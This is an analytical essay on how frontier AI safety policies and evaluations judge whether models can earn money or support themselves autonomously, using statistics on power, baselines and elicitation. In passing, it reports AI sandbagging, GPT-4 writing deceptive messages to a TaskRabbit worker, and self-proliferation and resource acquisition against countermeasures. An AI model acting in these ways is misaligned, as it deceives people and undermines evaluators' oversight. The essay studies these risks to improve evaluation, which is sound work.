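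OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law, compares models with human experts. In its middle tier for loss of control, a model's impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks. A model in the top tier could "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". For biological and chemical weapons, the framework also uses a baseline without modern AI, based on what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Its risk assessment chapter mentions the "methodological robustness" of results but sets no sample size, significance level or random baseline.

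OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include making money among the main dangers it tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts autonomous replication, including the ability to acquire resources, in a separate group of capabilities that need more research before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026.

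Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific about evaluations. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, developers should make a strong argument that the risk is low. Some thresholds do compare models with people, such as whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The policy's main sections set no requirements for sample size, statistical significance or random baselines.

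Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0, from September 2025.

No threshold in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents refers to a trading profit or a forecasting score, so under those policies such a result could only be one piece of evidence among several.

### A null result from a weak test

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can reliably earn money by itself, and wants to know how much one test should change that estimate. The test has a 30% chance of detecting the ability if the model has it, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't.

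Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and the test would flag 30 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 models without the ability. So 30 of the 75 flagged models, or 40%, would have the ability, compared with 70 of the 925 unflagged models, or about 8%.

A significant result therefore raises the probability from 10% to 40%, but the evaluator learns little from a null result, which lowers the probability only to 8%.

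| Power of the test | Probability after a significant result | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

More power makes a null result much more reassuring. It would take about five independent null results from the weak test to match one from the test with 80% power. Five runs of a trading agent in the same market would provide less evidence than five independent tests, because the runs share the same market conditions.

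An evaluator who can't collect more data could accept more false alarms. If the weak test flagged 20% of the models without the ability instead of 5%, its power would rise from 30% to about 61%, assuming normally distributed noise. After a null result, the probability that a model has the ability would fall to 5%, but only a quarter of the flagged models would have it.

The starting probability is a judgement, and it strongly affects the result. If the evaluator had started at 50%, perhaps because the model was very good at related tasks, a null result from the weak test would still leave a 42% chance that the model has the ability.

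### Which end of the confidence interval?

Someone who falsely claims that an agent can trade may lose money and credibility. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can do far more harm, because a developer may then release the model without adequate safeguards. Evidence that is too weak to show that an agent is skilled can therefore still justify a precaution.

Suppose missing the ability would do 20 times as much harm as taking the precaution, and the precaution would prevent that harm. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of the ability is above 5%. After a null result, that probability is 7.6% if the test had 30% power, so the developer should keep the precaution, but only 2.3% if the test had 80% power, so the developer could drop it.

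Sellers and safety evaluators also need to check different ends of a confidence interval. Suppose a model must earn $10 a day to pay for its own computing, and in a test it averages $6 a day, with a 95% interval from −$4 to $16. A company selling the agent can't claim that it makes money, because the lower end of the interval is below zero. A safety evaluator can't rule out that it could support itself, because the upper end is above $10.

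OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The EU Code similarly asks for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment.

Using the upper end of the interval also rewards better testing. A small, noisy test leaves a wide interval, so the developer can't rule out the danger and the safeguards stay. If developers had to add safeguards only after significant evidence of danger, they could easily avoid doing so by running a small test.

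Ruling out an ability is especially hard in trading. Wang's year-long runs are so noisy that an agent with a measured alpha of zero could plausibly have a true alpha of 14% a year.

### Ability that the test doesn't bring out

A confidence interval accounts for luck but not for weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or further training.

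Vending-Bench deliberately used a simple setup, partly to avoid favouring particular models. Its agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of their history, although they could save notes. A criminal who wanted to make money would have no reason to keep the agent so simple. In poker, written advice and software that selected it cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half, so a test without them would have missed much of what the model could do.

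Evaluations can underestimate a model's capabilities if they omit techniques that improve its performance. In a review of its first year of safety testing, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Shevlane and colleagues note that researchers discovered how much step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3 only many months after the model was created.

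More data can't solve this problem. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the setup fails to bring out the ability, in which case a capable model scores like an incapable one. Even with unlimited data, the test would then have a power of only 62%. If the initial probability that the model has the ability were 10%, a null result could not lower it below about 4%. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

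A model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. This would be hard to spot in a noisy domain such as poker, where an agent that sometimes folded a winning hand would look much like an unlucky or mediocre one. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging with better elicitation, its *Preparedness Framework* suggests using "a conservative upper bound" instead of the measured result.

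Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is a common method of elicitation, but it works badly for trading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions "pass@5" results, which allow five attempts, in weapons-related tests. The method is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker needs only one success and can see which attempt worked. But nobody can tell in advance which of five trading accounts will do best, and someone who funds all five earns their average return.

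### Making money without beating a market

Even a perfect measure of trading skill might be the wrong test of dangerous capability, because an agent that can't beat the market may still earn money through fraud, speed or ordinary work.

Suppose an agent needs $50 a day for computing, or $18,250 a year. With an alpha of 5% a year, which would be an outstanding result, it would need $365,000 in capital for its alpha to cover this. Someone with that much money could also buy an index fund. An agent that earned $50 a day from crowdwork would need almost no capital and no investing skill.

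*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one AI-run machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. This growth doesn't prove that the locations make a profit, particularly if a company is paying for the experiment, but it suggests that evaluators should look at ordinary businesses as well as financial markets.

Profit alone does not show strategic ability. The $2 million reportedly made on Kalshi, for example, might have come from speed or from exploiting biased prices, neither of which requires much understanding of politics.

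Good forecasts are only part of political strategy. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans, but someone can predict an election accurately without knowing how to win it. Strategy requires estimating how other people would respond to different actions. This is closer to answering conditional questions, on which AI did significantly worse in an early test. The game Diplomacy is more relevant here than poker because players have to persuade others to cooperate.

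A lucky gain can also matter, because $1 million won by gambling can buy as much computing power as $1 million earned by skill. But a skilled agent is more likely to repeat the gain. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents will obtain dangerous resources should therefore study skill, while someone monitoring a particular agent should also track how much money it has.

Shevlane and colleagues warn that the most dangerous situations will involve several capabilities at once, and that users or hired workers could supply some of them. For example, a wealthy human accomplice could fund a model that is bad at trading, so its poor trading record would be little reassurance about a plan that depends mainly on hacking or persuasion.

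Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by giving an agent a small budget and testing directly whether it can cover its computing costs by any available route. But a realistic test can cause harm. In an evaluation of GPT-4, testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the website TaskRabbit. Shevlane and colleagues note that, in the extreme, a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. Simulations such as Vending-Bench are less realistic but much safer.

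### Late warnings and false alarms

Strict standards of evidence can delay a warning. Showing with statistical significance that an agent beats the market could take decades. A harmful plan may also require much less skill than beating top professionals. For example, an agent could run a profitable scam while being worse at business than an average shopkeeper.

The EU Code adopts the precautionary principle, which favours early action when evidence is incomplete. Shevlane and colleagues worry that too much faith in evaluations could lead companies to release risky models with a false sense of security.

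A harmless model that took 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Repeated false alarms would give companies and governments a reason to ignore the next alarm. Responding to them can also be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches some "Critical" thresholds until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

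A rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever evaluators can't rule it out has another weakness. As models improve, evaluators may be unable to rule it out for any new model, and the rule would then no longer help to distinguish between them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

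Random and do-nothing baselines don't have to delay warnings, because researchers can run them in advance and use them to help interpret a score as soon as it arrives. Warnings come late when evaluators require a significant win over a strong human or market baseline before anyone acts. Evaluators should instead base the threshold on what the harm would require, such as earning enough to pay for computing.

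Testing in two stages would reduce both problems. Suppose a sensitive first test flags 95% of models with the ability and 30% of those without it. Flagged models get temporary safeguards and take a second, independent test, which flags 90% of models with the ability and 5% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 models have the ability, the results would be as follows.

| Outcome | Models | Share with the ability |
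|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by the first test | 635 | 0.8% |
| Flagged by the first test only | 266 | 3.6% |
| Flagged by both tests | 99 | 86% |

After the first test, 365 models would have temporary safeguards, most of them unnecessarily, but after the second only 99 would have lasting ones. With the same kind of noise, the second test would need about 1.8 times as much data as the first. Both tests would need good elicitation, because a setup that hides the ability in one would probably hide it in the other.

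OpenAI followed a similar sequence with its Astra model in cybersecurity. It first announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, then gathered more evidence. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concludes that the model meets it. A working attack on well-protected software is convincing evidence because it almost never happens by chance. A few profitable weeks of trading would be much weaker evidence, and a second test might still leave the question open.

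Evaluators can still use an inconclusive result if they report the smallest effect the test could have detected. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, proposes that developers make a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing a major training run. Such an argument could include a null result from a business simulation, but the developer should state the test's power, the strength of the elicitation and the largest profit that the data can't rule out. If that profit would cover the model's computing costs, the safety argument has to rest on something else, such as monitoring or limits on the model's access to money.
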